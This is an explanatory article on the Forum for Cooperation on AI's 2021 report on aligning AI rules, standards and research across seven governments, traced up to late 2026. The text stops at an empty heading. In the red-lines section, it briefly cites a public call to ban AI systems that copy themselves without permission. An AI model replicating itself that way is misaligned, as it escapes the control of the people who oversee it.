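# The Forum for Cooperation on AI's 2021 report on international AI cooperation

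## The forum, the 2021 report and its argument for cooperation

The Forum for Cooperation on AI (FCAI) is a series of dialogues on artificial intelligence policy between experts from companies, universities and civil society and officials of seven governments (Japan, Singapore, Australia, Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union). The Brookings Institution in Washington and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) in Brussels, both think tanks, run the forum. In October 2021, five of their researchers published 15 recommendations to these governments in *Strengthening international cooperation on AI* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2021). They asked the governments to make their AI rules compatible, develop technical standards together and run joint research projects.

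### Origins and method

Brookings and CEPS founded the forum in 2019 as a transatlantic dialogue among Canada, the EU, the UK and the US, and later added Australia, Japan and Singapore. It still meets. Elham Tabassi and two of the report's authors, Cameron Kerry and Andrea Renda, now lead it, according to Brookings.

Kerry had been general counsel and acting secretary of the US Commerce Department, where he led the Obama administration's work on consumer privacy. Joshua Meltzer had negotiated trade agreements for Australia. Renda, of CEPS, studies regulation. The other two were Alex Engler, a data scientist at Brookings, and Rosanna Fanni, a researcher at CEPS. The five drew on eight roundtables held over twelve months from June 2020, interviews with participants and their own research.

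The Forum for Cooperation on AI called its 2021 report a progress report and its recommendations preliminary. It planned to take the proposals back to officials, companies and civil society for consultation, then build the next round of dialogues on them. The views are the authors' own, so a government's taking part in the roundtables did not mean that it endorsed the report.

The report is easy to confuse with an earlier Brookings paper of almost the same title, *Strengthening international cooperation on artificial intelligence*, which Meltzer and Kerry addressed to the new Biden administration in February 2021. They saw American leadership in AI as challenged both by China and by other governments whose prescriptive rules might stifle innovation and discriminate against US technology firms. They urged the administration to align with the EU quickly, so that AI would not become a lasting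 source of transatlantic friction as privacy law had. They also wanted more use of trade agreements, an American-led project applying AI to a problem such as disease or climate change, and a common response to China that still allowed some cooperation.

Much of the October report's argument already appears there, including the point that countries with the same ethical principles can still write incompatible laws. In October, though, Kerry and Meltzer were writing with two colleagues from CEPS and for seven governments, and they treated the EU's draft law more as material for an agreement than as a threat to American firms.

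### AI policy in 2021

Canada adopted the first national AI strategy in 2017. Four years later, some 60 countries had an AI policy of some kind. In May 2019 the members of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted AI principles that include respect for human rights and the rule of law. By 2021, 42 countries had signed on, and the G20 had based its own principles on the OECD's. The G7 had also started the Global Partnership on AI, in which 18 countries and the EU worked with outside experts on subjects such as data governance and the future of work.

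There was much less binding law. The European Commission had proposed the EU AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, in April 2021, but the EU did not adopt it until 2024. Japan's government thought binding rules for AI across all sectors were unnecessary for the moment. Singapore relied on voluntary guidance, and the White House had told US agencies to avoid a precautionary approach. Governments had also only begun to set up ways to coordinate. The US and the EU had just created the Trade and Technology Council (TTC) to coordinate trade and technology policy. The G7 did not start the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers and a reporting framework, until 2023.

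### The argument from scale

Kerry and colleagues begin with research. Building AI takes data, computing power, knowledge and skilled people, and they argue that all four achieve more when countries pool them. Computing power is the clearest example. They cite an OpenAI estimate that the computing power used in the largest machine-learning experiments doubled every 3.4 months, and other estimates that training an advanced model costs anywhere from tens of thousands of dollars to more than a million, which small research groups struggle to afford. Their model for sharing is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which handles data from its collider through a network of 170 computing centres in 42 countries. Governments that each built their own capacity would duplicate one another's spending.

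To show that AI research already crosses borders, the 2021 report states that international teams wrote 27.8% of AI papers as of 2019. The figure comes from *Global Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Hu, Wang and Deng, 2020), which analysed 38,224 papers from 1985 to 2019 in a single database, the Web of Science. The executive summary also claims that AI is more collaborative across borders than many other fields of science and engineering, but this figure alone cannot support that claim without comparable figures for those fields.

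In *International Collaboration in Selected Critical and Emerging Fields* (2024), Boothby and Schneider, two analysts at the US National Science Foundation's statistics centre, found that 37% of US papers on AI between 2017 and 2022 had a co-author at a foreign institution, against 39% of US papers in all of science and engineering. AI papers were also less international than science as a whole in China, India, Japan, Germany and the UK. The trend over time fits the 2021 report better. From 2003 to 2022, the international share of AI papers rose from 24% to 39% in the US and from 36% to 66% in the UK, but in China it fell from 23% in 2015 to 16% in 2022.

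The same data cast doubt on another claim, that the seven governments together hold most of the world's AI research. China had a part in 35% of the AI articles published in 2022 and India in 18%. (A count of articles says nothing about their quality, and the seven may well have led on that.)

None of this refutes the argument from scale, since the cost of computing doesn't depend on who writes the papers. But AI researchers collaborated across borders less than the authors supposed. That could mean that governments have more to do, or that the largest producers feel less need for partners. Consistent with the second reading, Boothby and Schneider note that countries tend to collaborate less in fields where they have enough resources at home.

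### The cost of divergent rules

Most of the recommendations depend on the claim that a company selling an AI system in countries with different requirements may have to build a separate version of the model for each, and collect and store its data differently for each. Large companies have the engineers and lawyers to do this, but small ones may give up on some of the markets. Kerry and colleagues worry especially about specialized firms that make one component and license it to others. They imagine a product that combines a language model from Canada, video analysis from Japan and network analysis from France, which would be hard to sell if each part had to meet different rules in every market.

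They cite the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, as a precedent because it appears to have hurt advertising revenue less at Google and Facebook than at smaller firms. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because it suggests that one demanding law can burden small firms more than large ones but doesn't isolate the cost of differences between laws.

They take their evidence of that cost from finance, writing that the OECD estimated in 2018 that regulatory divergence costs the industry about $780 billion a year, or 5 to 10% of institutions' annual turnover. The report's own endnote shows that the estimate actually came from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC) and Business at OECD, a group that represents companies at the OECD. According to IFAC's *Patchwork Financial Regulation a $780 Billion Drag on the Economy* (2018), the two bodies surveyed more than 250 regulatory and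 compliance leaders at major financial institutions and "conservatively inferred" the total from the findings. The total is therefore extrapolated from costs reported by people in the industry, and both organizations that published it were calling for more alignment. It also doesn't subtract anything for harm that the differing national rules may have prevented.

The report also states, again crediting the OECD, that divergence costs small financial firms more than large ones. This claim is based on the same survey, in which institutions with a turnover below $100 million were twice as likely as larger ones to face very material costs.

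Divergent AI rules could plausibly impose the same kind of cost, because compliance has fixed costs, each additional rulebook adds to them, and small firms have less revenue to spread them over. The survey's figures don't show how large that cost would be for AI. Banks answer to supervisors in every country where they operate, under rules that had expanded since the 2008 financial crisis, while AI in 2021 had few binding rules of its own that could diverge. The burden also varied a good deal within the survey, with 92% of respondents in capital markets reporting material costs and 66% in professional services. Kerry and colleagues offer no estimate for AI itself.

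### Trade, global problems and democratic values

Governments can also hinder AI through trade policy. They may require companies to keep data inside the country, or favour domestic firms, in the name of digital sovereignty. This shrinks the market for any one product and reduces the incentive to invest in it. Kerry and colleagues want trade agreements to commit governments to international standards and to keep data moving across borders. The openness they propose is mainly among partners, since they also want the seven governments to coordinate export controls and the screening of foreign investment to keep certain AI technologies from nondemocratic governments.

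The authors make a standard public goods argument for joint work on global problems. Better climate models or earlier warning of pandemics would benefit everyone, so no company has enough reason to pay for them, and they need more data than one country holds. The authors also think officials who disagree about ethics and risk in the abstract might settle their differences sooner if they had a particular project to work on.

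Democratic values are relevant because developers cannot determine what to build from principles alone. For instance, making a system explainable may mean giving up some accuracy, and a principle that requires both does not specify how much accuracy to give up. The authors wanted the seven governments to work through such choices together, partly to offer an alternative to China's use of AI for surveillance.

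### Why early, and why short of harmonization

Kerry and colleagues thought alignment "easier to achieve now than later", because no country had yet written its AI policy into law. Their best example is the definition of AI. While the EU's draft was still before legislators, other governments could influence its wording or adopt something similar. Once several countries had enacted different definitions, each would have to amend a law that companies and regulators had already adapted to in order to align them. Kerry and colleagues did not quantify the harm from delay, but the history of privacy law that Meltzer and Kerry had cited in February is evidence of it.

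Moving early also has drawbacks, which the report acknowledges in the case of technical standards. It advises waiting until a technology has reached some maturity, because good standards need data and experience of use. The same could hold for a legal definition or a list of high-risk uses. To the extent that it addresses this problem, the report recommends keeping the definition broad and technology-neutral and updating it jointly.

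The 2021 report argues for regulatory alignment, which means making different countries' rules compatible without making them the same. According to the report, countries have legitimate differences in legal tradition, economic structure and strategic priorities, and can learn from one another's experiments. It borrows a range of methods for alignment from the OECD. In the loosest, governments only exchange information, as in the FCAI. Mutual recognition goes further, with each country keeping its own rules but accepting the other's approvals. In the most binding, a supranational body sets one rule for all, which the report considers unlikely for AI.

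### The 15 recommendations

Some terms recur in the recommendations. A risk-based approach regulates uses of AI more strictly the more harm they could cause. Red lines are uses of AI that governments agree to ban. A regulatory sandbox lets a firm test a product under supervision while the regulator relaxes or clarifies some rules. Standards development organizations (SDOs) write voluntary technical standards by consensus. The main ones here are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the engineers' association IEEE.

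The table uses the three groups from *Why international cooperation matters in the development of artificial intelligence strategies*, a Brookings commentary that introduced the report.

| Group | Recommendation | Time frame in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory alignment | R1. Consider international cooperation when drafting national AI policies | Short for national declarations; a joint one later |
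| | R2. Refine a common approach to responsible AI | Short |
| | R3. Agree on a common, technology-neutral definition of AI | Relatively short |
| | R4. Agree on the contours of a risk-based approach | Short for general agreement; longer for classifying risks |
| | R5. Establish red lines | A limited first list, then gradual additions |
| | R6. Strengthen cooperation by sector | Relatively short, starting with health care, transport and finance |
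| | R7. Create a joint platform for regulatory learning and experiments, including sandboxes | Short |
| | R8. Exchange practices on the use of AI in government | Short to begin; longer to collect experience |
| | R9. Step up cooperation on accountability, such as audits | None |
| | R10. Assess the impact of AI on international data governance | None |
| Technical standards | R11. Develop international standards step by step | None |
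| | R12. Coordinate on standards and encourage Chinese participation on industry-led terms | None |
| | R13. Extend trade rules on standards from goods to services | None |
| | R14. Increase funding for participation in SDOs | None |
| Joint research | R15. Develop criteria and governance for large international projects | Near term |

Kerry and colleagues promised to state whether governments could carry out each recommendation in the short term or only over a longer period. They did not do this for R9 to R14, the whole group on standards. They also gave no calendar dates, but it is now late 2026, five years after the report, and the "short term" has passed by any ordinary reading.

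The proposals also depend on one another to different degrees. Red lines (R5) require some agreement on responsible AI (R2) and risk (R4), while the platform for experiments (R7) and the joint research (R15) could go ahead without any other agreement between governments.

### Funding and reception

Brookings disclosed in the report that its donors include Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Salesforce, as well as the US State Department, the World Bank and the consultancy McKinsey. Facebook, Google and Microsoft were also donor members of CEPS. The two institutes stated that no donation had influenced the findings, but outsiders cannot verify this. Companies that sell AI in all seven markets stand to gain from compatible rules and industry-led standards bodies, both of which the report favours. The report also favours audits and outright bans on some uses, which the same companies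 had less reason to welcome.

The report was launched at a Brookings event on 27 October 2021. CEPS's *FCAI publishes progress report "Strengthening international cooperation on AI"* (2021) had announced its publication the day before. Nadine Dorries, the British secretary of state for digital affairs, whose government held the G7 presidency that year, called the report "excellent" and a "helpful step". Officials from Australia, Canada and the United States then discussed it with representatives of IBM and Twitter. The audience was friendly and consisted largely of governments that had taken part in the dialogues. Brookings's account of the event does not mention any of them committing to a particular recommendation.

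## Aligning AI regulation: definitions, risk levels and prohibited uses

Recommendations R3 to R10 concern the content of AI rules. R3 to R5 matter most because the definition of AI determines which systems a law covers, the risk level determines how strictly it regulates them, and red lines determine which uses it forbids.

### A common definition of AI (R3)

Two governments could write identical duties for AI and still regulate different products if they defined AI differently. Kerry and colleagues therefore asked the seven governments to agree on one broad definition that does not depend on any particular technique. They argued that a narrow definition would become outdated quickly, and that developers could get around it more easily by combining several techniques in one product. They conceded that it would let a regulator worried about machine learning target just that.

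The EU, the US and the OECD defined AI differently in 2021. The EU's draft law defined it as software that used a technique from an annexed list (machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based methods, or statistical methods) and produced outputs such as predictions or decisions for human-defined objectives. The US definition in the report came from the defence authorization law for 2019 and offered five alternatives. Several compared the machine with a person, for example by including systems that solve tasks requiring human-like perception or planning. The OECD's definition covered any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives, without listing techniques or comparing the system with people. The US was closer to the OECD than the report's table of definitions suggests, because Congress had also written the OECD's wording into the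 National AI Initiative Act of 2020.

In November 2023 the OECD's members revised their definition. Objectives can now be implicit, so a goal that a model picks up from its training data counts. Outputs now include content, such as text and images from generative AI, and the system must infer from its input how to generate outputs. EU legislators adopted this wording almost unchanged in the final AI Act and dropped the list of techniques. This comes close to fulfilling R3, although OECD members can still keep other definitions in their own laws, and Singapore is not a member.

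Some systems are hard to classify even under a shared definition of AI. Suppose a city pays housing benefit through a computer program whose rules officials wrote by hand, with none learned from data. If a household's income over the past year is below one threshold and its rent is above another, the program pays a fixed share of the difference.

Under the 2021 draft, this program was probably AI. It is software that produces decisions, so the only open question is whether it used one of the listed techniques, which included logic-based methods and expert systems. In *How the EU's Flawed Artificial Intelligence Regulation Endangers the Social Safety Net*, Human Rights Watch read the draft as covering rule-based programs that calculate benefits, even though they would not count as AI under most technical definitions. A lawyer could have argued that a fixed formula is not an expert system.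 If the program did count as AI, it would have been high-risk, because the draft's list of high-risk uses included decisions by public authorities to grant or reduce benefits.

The final Act kept benefits decisions on that list, but the city's program no longer counts as AI because it doesn't infer anything. The Act's preamble excludes systems that follow rules defined only by people. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) treat software that follows fixed, human-written rules as "basic data processing". But they also count expert systems as AI, including early medical programs that drew conclusions from doctors' encoded knowledge. If the city stored its rules in a knowledge base and had a reasoning engine apply them, the program might fall under the Act even though it would still pay each household the same amount as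 before. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle such a case.

AlgorithmWatch and the digital rights group Access Now objected when member states first proposed a narrower definition of AI. In *Protect people's rights, don't narrow down the scope of the AI Act*, they argued that a system's effect on people should matter more than its technology, and warned that agencies could escape the law by choosing simpler software.

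Simple software can do harm. Human Rights Watch describes a January 2021 update to the French benefits system that delayed or miscalculated housing allowances for 1 to 2% of about six million recipients, by the agency's own estimate. In Britain, the program behind the Universal Credit benefit counted wages by calendar month, so people who received two paychecks in one month could lose much of their payment. Neither error required machine learning. But a definition that covered every formula would make ordinary spreadsheets subject to high-risk duties, and other laws still apply to the city's program, including the GDPR, which restricts fully automated decisions with legal effects.

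### Sorting uses by risk (R4)

Most of the seven governments had endorsed a risk-based approach by 2021, but this committed them to very little. Kerry and colleagues listed the questions the governments still had to agree on. A good test case for these questions is SyRI, a program the Dutch government used until 2020 to score residents for their risk of benefits and tax fraud. It combined records of people's jobs, debts, housing and education, and flagged suspects to agencies, which then had up to two years to open an investigation.

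Governments must first decide which risks to take into account. Some are easy to identify, such as the risks to privacy and equal treatment from SyRI, the Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud. The report adds collective risks that existing assessments can miss: the collapse of critical infrastructure, harm to the democratic process, scientific fields' dependence on models nobody can fully explain, and unplanned interactions between algorithms.

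Using AI to catch fraud also has benefits, such as saving public money. Whether it is better overall depends on what the agency would do without it, and inspectors who choose cases by hand may discriminate too. Kerry and colleagues even suggest that failing to use a safe, well-established AI system could sometimes be irresponsible.

The European Commission had moved from two risk levels in 2020 to four in its draft law, and a German expert commission had proposed five. The report recommends a shared record of how each country classifies each use. Even if countries disagreed, developers could look up where their product would count as high-risk.

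It is not obvious who should assess the system, because the developer knows how the algorithm works, while the agency that buys it knows what happens to a person with a high score. The EU draft let most developers of high-risk systems assess their own systems, and required outside assessment mainly for products already under safety law and for remote biometric identification. Human Rights Watch objected that the draft placed most of the duties on developers and few on the agencies. The final Act partly addressed this objection by requiring public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use most high-risk systems.

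Finally, risks can appear after release, especially if a system keeps learning. Kerry and colleagues suggest repeated assessments, monitoring, a way for people to seek redress, and withdrawing the system if nothing else works. SyRI gave people no effective redress. A Dutch court ruled in February 2020 that people could not challenge their scores without knowing how the algorithm calculated them, and that this violated their right to privacy.

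The US was still preparing its answer to these questions when the report appeared. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It organizes an institution's work into four functions: govern (assign responsibility), map (identify the context and the risks), measure, and manage.

| Question | EU AI Act | NIST framework |
|---|---|---|
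| Which risks? | Health, safety and fundamental rights | Harm to people, organizations and ecosystems |
| Against which benefits? | Legislators weighed them when they drew up the lists of uses | Each organization weighs them and sets its own tolerance for risk |
| Classified how? | Prohibited, high-risk, subject to transparency duties, or free of duties; separate rules for general-purpose models | No fixed levels |
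| Assessed by whom? | Usually the developer; outside bodies in some cases | The organization, with independent reviewers where possible |
| After release? | Compulsory monitoring, incident reports and correction | Recommended monitoring, appeals and shutdown plans |

A company can use the NIST framework to organize the work that the EU AI Act requires, so the two are compatible in practice. But the framework is voluntary, and two firms could follow it faithfully and reach opposite decisions about the same product. The Act is also narrower than its reputation suggests, since the vast majority of AI systems face no requirements under it, according to the European Commission.

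The United States and the European Union tried to bring their approaches together. In December 2022, through their Trade and Technology Council, they published a Joint Roadmap in which they promised to develop shared terms, cooperate on standards and measurement tools, and track risks jointly. They published a first list of 65 agreed terms in May 2023. The list helps officials compare their rules, but it doesn't address how to classify uses, which is the harder part of R4.

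Alex Engler, who co-wrote the 2021 report, compared the EU and US approaches for Brookings in April 2023. He found that they agreed on the risk-based principle and on what makes AI trustworthy, but that their specifics had more differences than similarities. The EU was writing central legislation, while the US relied on many separate agencies, often without new legal powers. He expected serious misalignment over online platforms and over decisions such as hiring and lending. As the report had predicted, the two sides agreed quickly on the general idea, but this had not produced compatible rules.

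### Red lines (R5)

Kerry and colleagues suggested putting generalized social scoring by governments on the first, short list of banned uses. In such scoring, a rating of a person's overall conduct affects how the state treats them. A joint ban would also give democracies a collective answer to China's use of AI.

This was an easy first item to choose, perhaps too easy. In November 2021, a month after the report, UNESCO's member states, including China, adopted a recommendation that AI should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance. Because the recommendation was non-binding and China could accept it, it was not much of a counterpoint to China.

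The EU had to write a ban on social scoring that courts could apply. Its draft covered only scoring by public authorities. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, extended the ban to private companies in a 2021 compromise text. The final Act bans scores based on social behaviour or personal traits if they lead to bad treatment that is in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to the behaviour. People could still dispute whether these conditions cover fraud scores like SyRI's. An agency that scores claimants only on their benefits records is more likely to stay within the law than one that also uses their debts and schooling.

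Human Rights Watch's *EU Artificial Intelligence Regulation Should Ban Social Scoring* (2023) reports that the organization and two digital rights groups had asked legislators for a stronger ban on social scoring, citing investigations in five European countries where scoring systems had disrupted people's access to social security.

The Act also goes well beyond the report's example by banning harmful manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable people, crime prediction based on profiling alone, the untargeted scraping of facial images, emotion recognition at work and in schools, and biometric sorting by traits such as race or religion. Police may not use live facial recognition in public places, except for listed purposes such as finding a missing person. These bans have applied since February 2025. The EU adopted them on its own, whereas R5 recommended a list shared by all seven governments.

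In September 2025, more than 200 public figures, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, renewed the demand for an international list. Their Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026. Its examples included social scoring, as well as two dangers that the 2021 report had barely considered, AI control of nuclear weapons and systems that copy themselves without permission. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, describe nine G7 declarations and a renewed appeal by the UN secretary-general for controls on autonomous weapons, but no agreed list of red lines.

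### Sectors, experiments, public buyers and audits (R6 to R9)

Recommendation R6 was that regulators in the same field should work together. This would help with medical devices, for example, which the US sorts into three risk classes, while Japan and the EU each use four and define them differently. In October 2021, the month the report came out, the American, Canadian and British medical device regulators jointly issued ten principles for machine learning in these devices.

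Under R7, the governments would share the results of regulatory sandboxes, and a trial completed in one country might eventually count in the others. The final AI Act requires every EU member state to set up a sandbox or join another's, but it does not create the platform across seven governments that Kerry and colleagues had in mind.

R8 concerned AI in government. Public agencies buy so much that common purchasing requirements could push the whole market toward trustworthy AI. The US has since used its purchasing power for a different end. According to Tanner and colleagues, a June 2026 presidential memorandum on AI in national security orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products.

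R9 aimed to make methods for auditing AI compatible, so that an audit in one country would be useful in another. NIST now has agreements with five leading American developers to evaluate models before release. These agreements are still far from an international market in independent audits, which participants in the forum's July 2026 dialogue generally agreed was needed in addition to the government institutes.

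### Moving personal data across the Atlantic (R10)

R10 was a recommendation that governments study how data rules affect AI research. The most pressing case was the transfer of personal data from the EU to the US. The GDPR lets companies send personal data abroad freely only if the European Commission finds that the destination gives it "essentially equivalent" protection. Otherwise they need another legal basis, usually a contract with standard clauses that the Commission has approved.

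The US has never had a general privacy law like the GDPR, so it and the EU negotiated the Privacy Shield, under which American companies promised to follow European principles. The EU's Court of Justice struck it down in July 2020, in Schrems II, because American intelligence agencies could access the data and Europeans had no guaranteed redress in US courts. The court upheld standard contractual clauses for data transfers, but a contract between two companies does not bind an intelligence agency. Companies therefore had to check the destination country's laws and add safeguards, or keep the data in Europe.

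Kerry and colleagues thought the United States' lack of a general privacy law weakened its case for free data flows, and that European regulators read the GDPR so narrowly that it hindered research. They cited a 2021 report in which Europe's science academies found no workable way to share health data abroad for public research. One technical remedy is federated learning, which trains a model on data in several places without moving the data. In 2019, ten drug companies agreed to use it to learn from one another's trials.

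According to the report, the EU and the United States might reach a new deal that could serve as a stopgap, but someone would inevitably challenge it in court. President Biden limited surveillance by executive order in October 2022 and created a body to hear Europeans' complaints. The Commission approved the resulting Data Privacy Framework in July 2023, and American companies that sign up to it can again receive personal data from the EU without special clauses. The EU's General Court rejected a challenge by the French politician Philippe Latombe in September 2025. He appealed to the Court of Justice, which had struck down both earlier arrangements. The framework also depends partly on an executive order that any president can revoke, so relying on it is risky for a research project that needs European data for ten years.

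### The position in late 2026

Governments on both sides of the Atlantic have loosened or postponed their demands on developers. The EU adopted the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to its digital laws. Tanner and colleagues report that it defers the AI Act's high-risk duties by 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits. The bans remain in force, and the transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026. But the high-risk duties were the core of the EU's risk-based approach, and no company has yet had to comply with them, five years after the report urged other governments to align with similar rules.

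In the US, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The government will designate certain advanced models as "covered frontier models" through a classified process, and their developers may give it access for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly rules out compulsory licences or approval. It doesn't mention testing and gives NIST only a consultative role. On the questions in R4, it identifies which models deserve attention, but not who assesses them or what should follow from a bad result.

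The EU and the US do at least both treat the most capable general-purpose models as a separate category now, whatever people use them for. The report did not foresee this category; the debate in 2021 was about classifying uses.

An old objection to regulatory alignment is that it can weaken protection, because the governments with the strictest rules have the most to give up and the least demanding rules are often the easiest to agree on. Kerry and colleagues reply that not cooperating is the greater danger, and that alignment prevents a race to the bottom in which countries may relax their rules to attract investment and companies can move to wherever the rules are weakest.

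The history of the definition gives the objection some support. The EU adopted nearly the same wording as its partners, and its law stopped covering hand-written benefits software in the process. Alignment was only part of the cause, since member states had pushed for a narrower definition well before the OECD revised its own. The Digital Omnibus fits the report's reply better. In July 2026 the EU warned a UN meeting against a race to the bottom. That same summer, it postponed its own high-risk duties while the US declined to impose any. Competition with the US was probably one reason for the delay, though the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were also late.

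The reply holds only if governments agree on a binding minimum. Of these proposals, R5 answers the objection best, because a shared list of prohibited uses would set such a minimum while leaving each government free to be stricter. A common definition or a voluntary framework would not set one.

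## Technical standards and joint research projects

A technical standard is a document setting out agreed terms, methods or requirements. Companies are usually free to ignore standards, but some become hard to ignore in practice, which is why the 2021 report devoted four recommendations (R11 to R14) to them. The last recommendation, R15, was that governments should run large research projects together.

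### How a voluntary standard gains force

Kerry and colleagues point out that companies around the world adopted earlier ISO and IEC standards so widely that following them became a condition of entering the market. Suppose a hospital's contract for diagnostic software requires the supplier to hold a certificate under a particular ISO standard. A supplier that loses the certificate breaks the contract, even though no law required it to have one. If enough hospitals include the same clause, nobody can sell to them without the certificate.

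Governments can also refer to a standard in legislation, and the EU has a formal system for this. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies, mainly CEN and CENELEC, to write a "harmonised" standard for a legal requirement. Once the Commission publishes the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that companies following the standard meet the requirement. A company may comply in another way, but it must then show that its method is good enough. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a briefing updated in October 2026, only harmonised standards carry this presumption. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models does not carry it, although the Commission presents the code as a comparable tool.

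Software can become a standard without any committee if enough people use it. The report's examples are TensorFlow and PyTorch, the free machine-learning tools from Google and Facebook. A later example is the Model Context Protocol, a method for connecting AI models to other software. Anthropic released it in 2024, and its main competitors adopted it within months. Kerry and colleagues concluded that countries with a strong AI industry would lead on standards too.

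### Terminology first (R11)

The report recommends that standards development organizations (SDOs) start with terms and definitions, since two laboratories cannot compare their measurements of bias if they define bias differently. The SDOs would then move on to standards for risk management and for how organizations are run, and write standards for particular applications as experience accumulated.

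ISO and IEC followed roughly this order. Their joint committee on AI, formed in 2017, published a vocabulary in 2022, guidance on risk management in early 2023, and ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organization, in December 2023. The committee was already working on terminology when the report appeared, so R11 mostly described existing good practice.

To follow ISO/IEC 42001, an organization adopts an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and effects on people, chooses controls, audits itself and corrects any problems it finds. An outside auditor can then certify it. The certificate covers the organization's management and doesn't guarantee that any product is accurate or fair, so two certified companies could sell hiring tools with very different error rates.

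R11 also proposed a database of national and international AI standards under development. Several databases now exist. Britain opened its AI Standards Hub in 2022, and the EU-funded project StandICT.eu keeps a repository. The closest to what the report described is a joint database with several hundred entries, which ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) launched in 2025. However, the seven governments did not create it, and the report questioned the credibility of the ITU, a UN agency, on AI standards, partly because of perceived Chinese influence.

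### Voting and China's role (R12)

Each country has one national member in ISO and one in IEC, with one vote. A draft standard passes if at least two-thirds of the votes are in favour and no more than a quarter are against. Suppose countries cast 40 votes, 29 for and 11 against. The 29 votes are 72.5% of the total, which meets the two-thirds test. But the 11 votes are 27.5%, which is more than a quarter, so the draft fails. It would pass with 30 for and 10 against. (The report's annex gives the limit as "less than 25 percent", under which even that draft would fail, but the ISO and IEC directives allow exactly a quarter.)

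ISO and IEC apply the two-thirds test only to countries that take part in the committee, but they apply the one-quarter limit on votes against to every country that votes. If both tests counted the same votes, the two-thirds test would be redundant, because a draft with at most a quarter against would have at least three-quarters in favour. For example, if 15 committee members split 9 to 6 in favour and 25 other countries all vote yes, only 15% of the 40 votes are against, but the draft fails because only 60% of the committee members support it.

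Kerry and colleagues gave the voting rules as the main reason China had not dominated ISO and IEC. In a ballot of 40 countries, China would need ten others to block a draft and 29 others to pass one. They also thought that committees of specialists gave little support to proposals that served a government's agenda but lacked technical merit. At IEEE, where individuals can join and vote, a country can gain influence by sending more people, but they believed that respect for expertise had kept any single country from dominating there too.

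The report calls this evidence anecdotal. Voting power is also an incomplete measure of influence, because votes come late in the process, after chairs and editors have shaped the draft. The rule limits the US as much as China, while the EU's member states can cast up to 27 votes between them.

Kerry and colleagues wanted China to stay in these bodies. If it left, the world might end up with two sets of AI standards, and China could spread its own through the Digital Silk Road, its programme for exporting internet infrastructure. Some Chinese participants had also reportedly made useful contributions. But Kerry and colleagues worried that China would use international standards to sell its AI abroad while keeping its home market closed. R12 therefore encouraged China to take part, but also called for the seven governments to agree on trade and other measures against anyone who used SDOs strategically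 to slow down or stall the work.

The threat of penalties is harder to defend than the encouragement. An honest technical objection can delay a standard as much as a tactical one, and the report gives no test for telling them apart. It also doesn't specify a penalty. If governments used trade measures to punish conduct in a committee, they would bring into the committee the geopolitical rivalry that the report was meant to keep out. There is no sign that the seven governments ever agreed on such penalties.

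### Trade rules (R13)

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. This duty covers only goods. If Japan wrote its own rule for hospital scanners with built-in AI, other members could ask why it had not used an ISO or IEC standard. The duty would not apply to a rule about a foreign AI service to which the hospital sent its images. The WTO's services agreement treats international standards only as a factor in judging whether certain national rules are too burdensome.

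Kerry and colleagues recommended extending the duty to services, where they expected most AI standards to apply, first in trade agreements between a few countries and later in the WTO. They also suggested linking participation in bodies such as ISO and IEC to compliance with core WTO commitments. The WTO agreement still covers only goods. Support for the related proposal for free data flows has weakened. The US stopped backing such rules in the WTO's e-commerce talks in October 2023, and the text that most participants settled on in July 2024 left them out.

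### The European standards for the AI Act

The EU has had the most trouble with the timing of standards, because its legislators set dates for the high-risk duties before the standards existed. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025, and it later extended the deadline to August 2025. European Parliament Research reports that the two bodies missed both deadlines, and that the EU gave this as one reason for postponing the duties.

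In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to save time by skipping the final vote on drafts that had been approved at the public enquiry, the stage at which outsiders can comment. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary. When the vote is skipped, the bodies address comments from the enquiry only in the next version of the standard. If a trade union found a serious fault in a draft, the standard could therefore be published with that fault, and the union would have to wait for a revision.

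The first of the standards, EN 18286, covers the quality management system that developers of high-risk AI must have. It was adopted on 12 July 2026 and took legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission published the reference, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates in saying that the standard "changes everything", since EN 18286 supports one article of the Act, and the standards on subjects such as risk management, logging and cybersecurity were still unfinished in October.

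The European committee wrote its own standard instead of adopting ISO/IEC 42001, because the ISO standard lets an organization decide how much risk it will accept, while the Act protects people's health, safety and rights whatever the organization prefers. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, Adam Leon Smith called the result a "home-grown European Standard" and noted that it had overtaken a draft based on ISO and IEC work. A company may now want the ISO certificate for its customers and EN 18286 for the EU. Much of the work overlaps, but this is still a small case of the duplication that Kerry and colleagues hoped international standards would prevent.

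The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the Commission plans to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four. The plan includes clearer deadlines and clearer rules on "common specifications", a back-up for when no standard is ready. Four years is still a long time in AI. On that schedule, a committee that began work when the 2021 report came out would have finished in late 2025, after generative AI had become a mass product.

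### Who decides questions of rights (R14)

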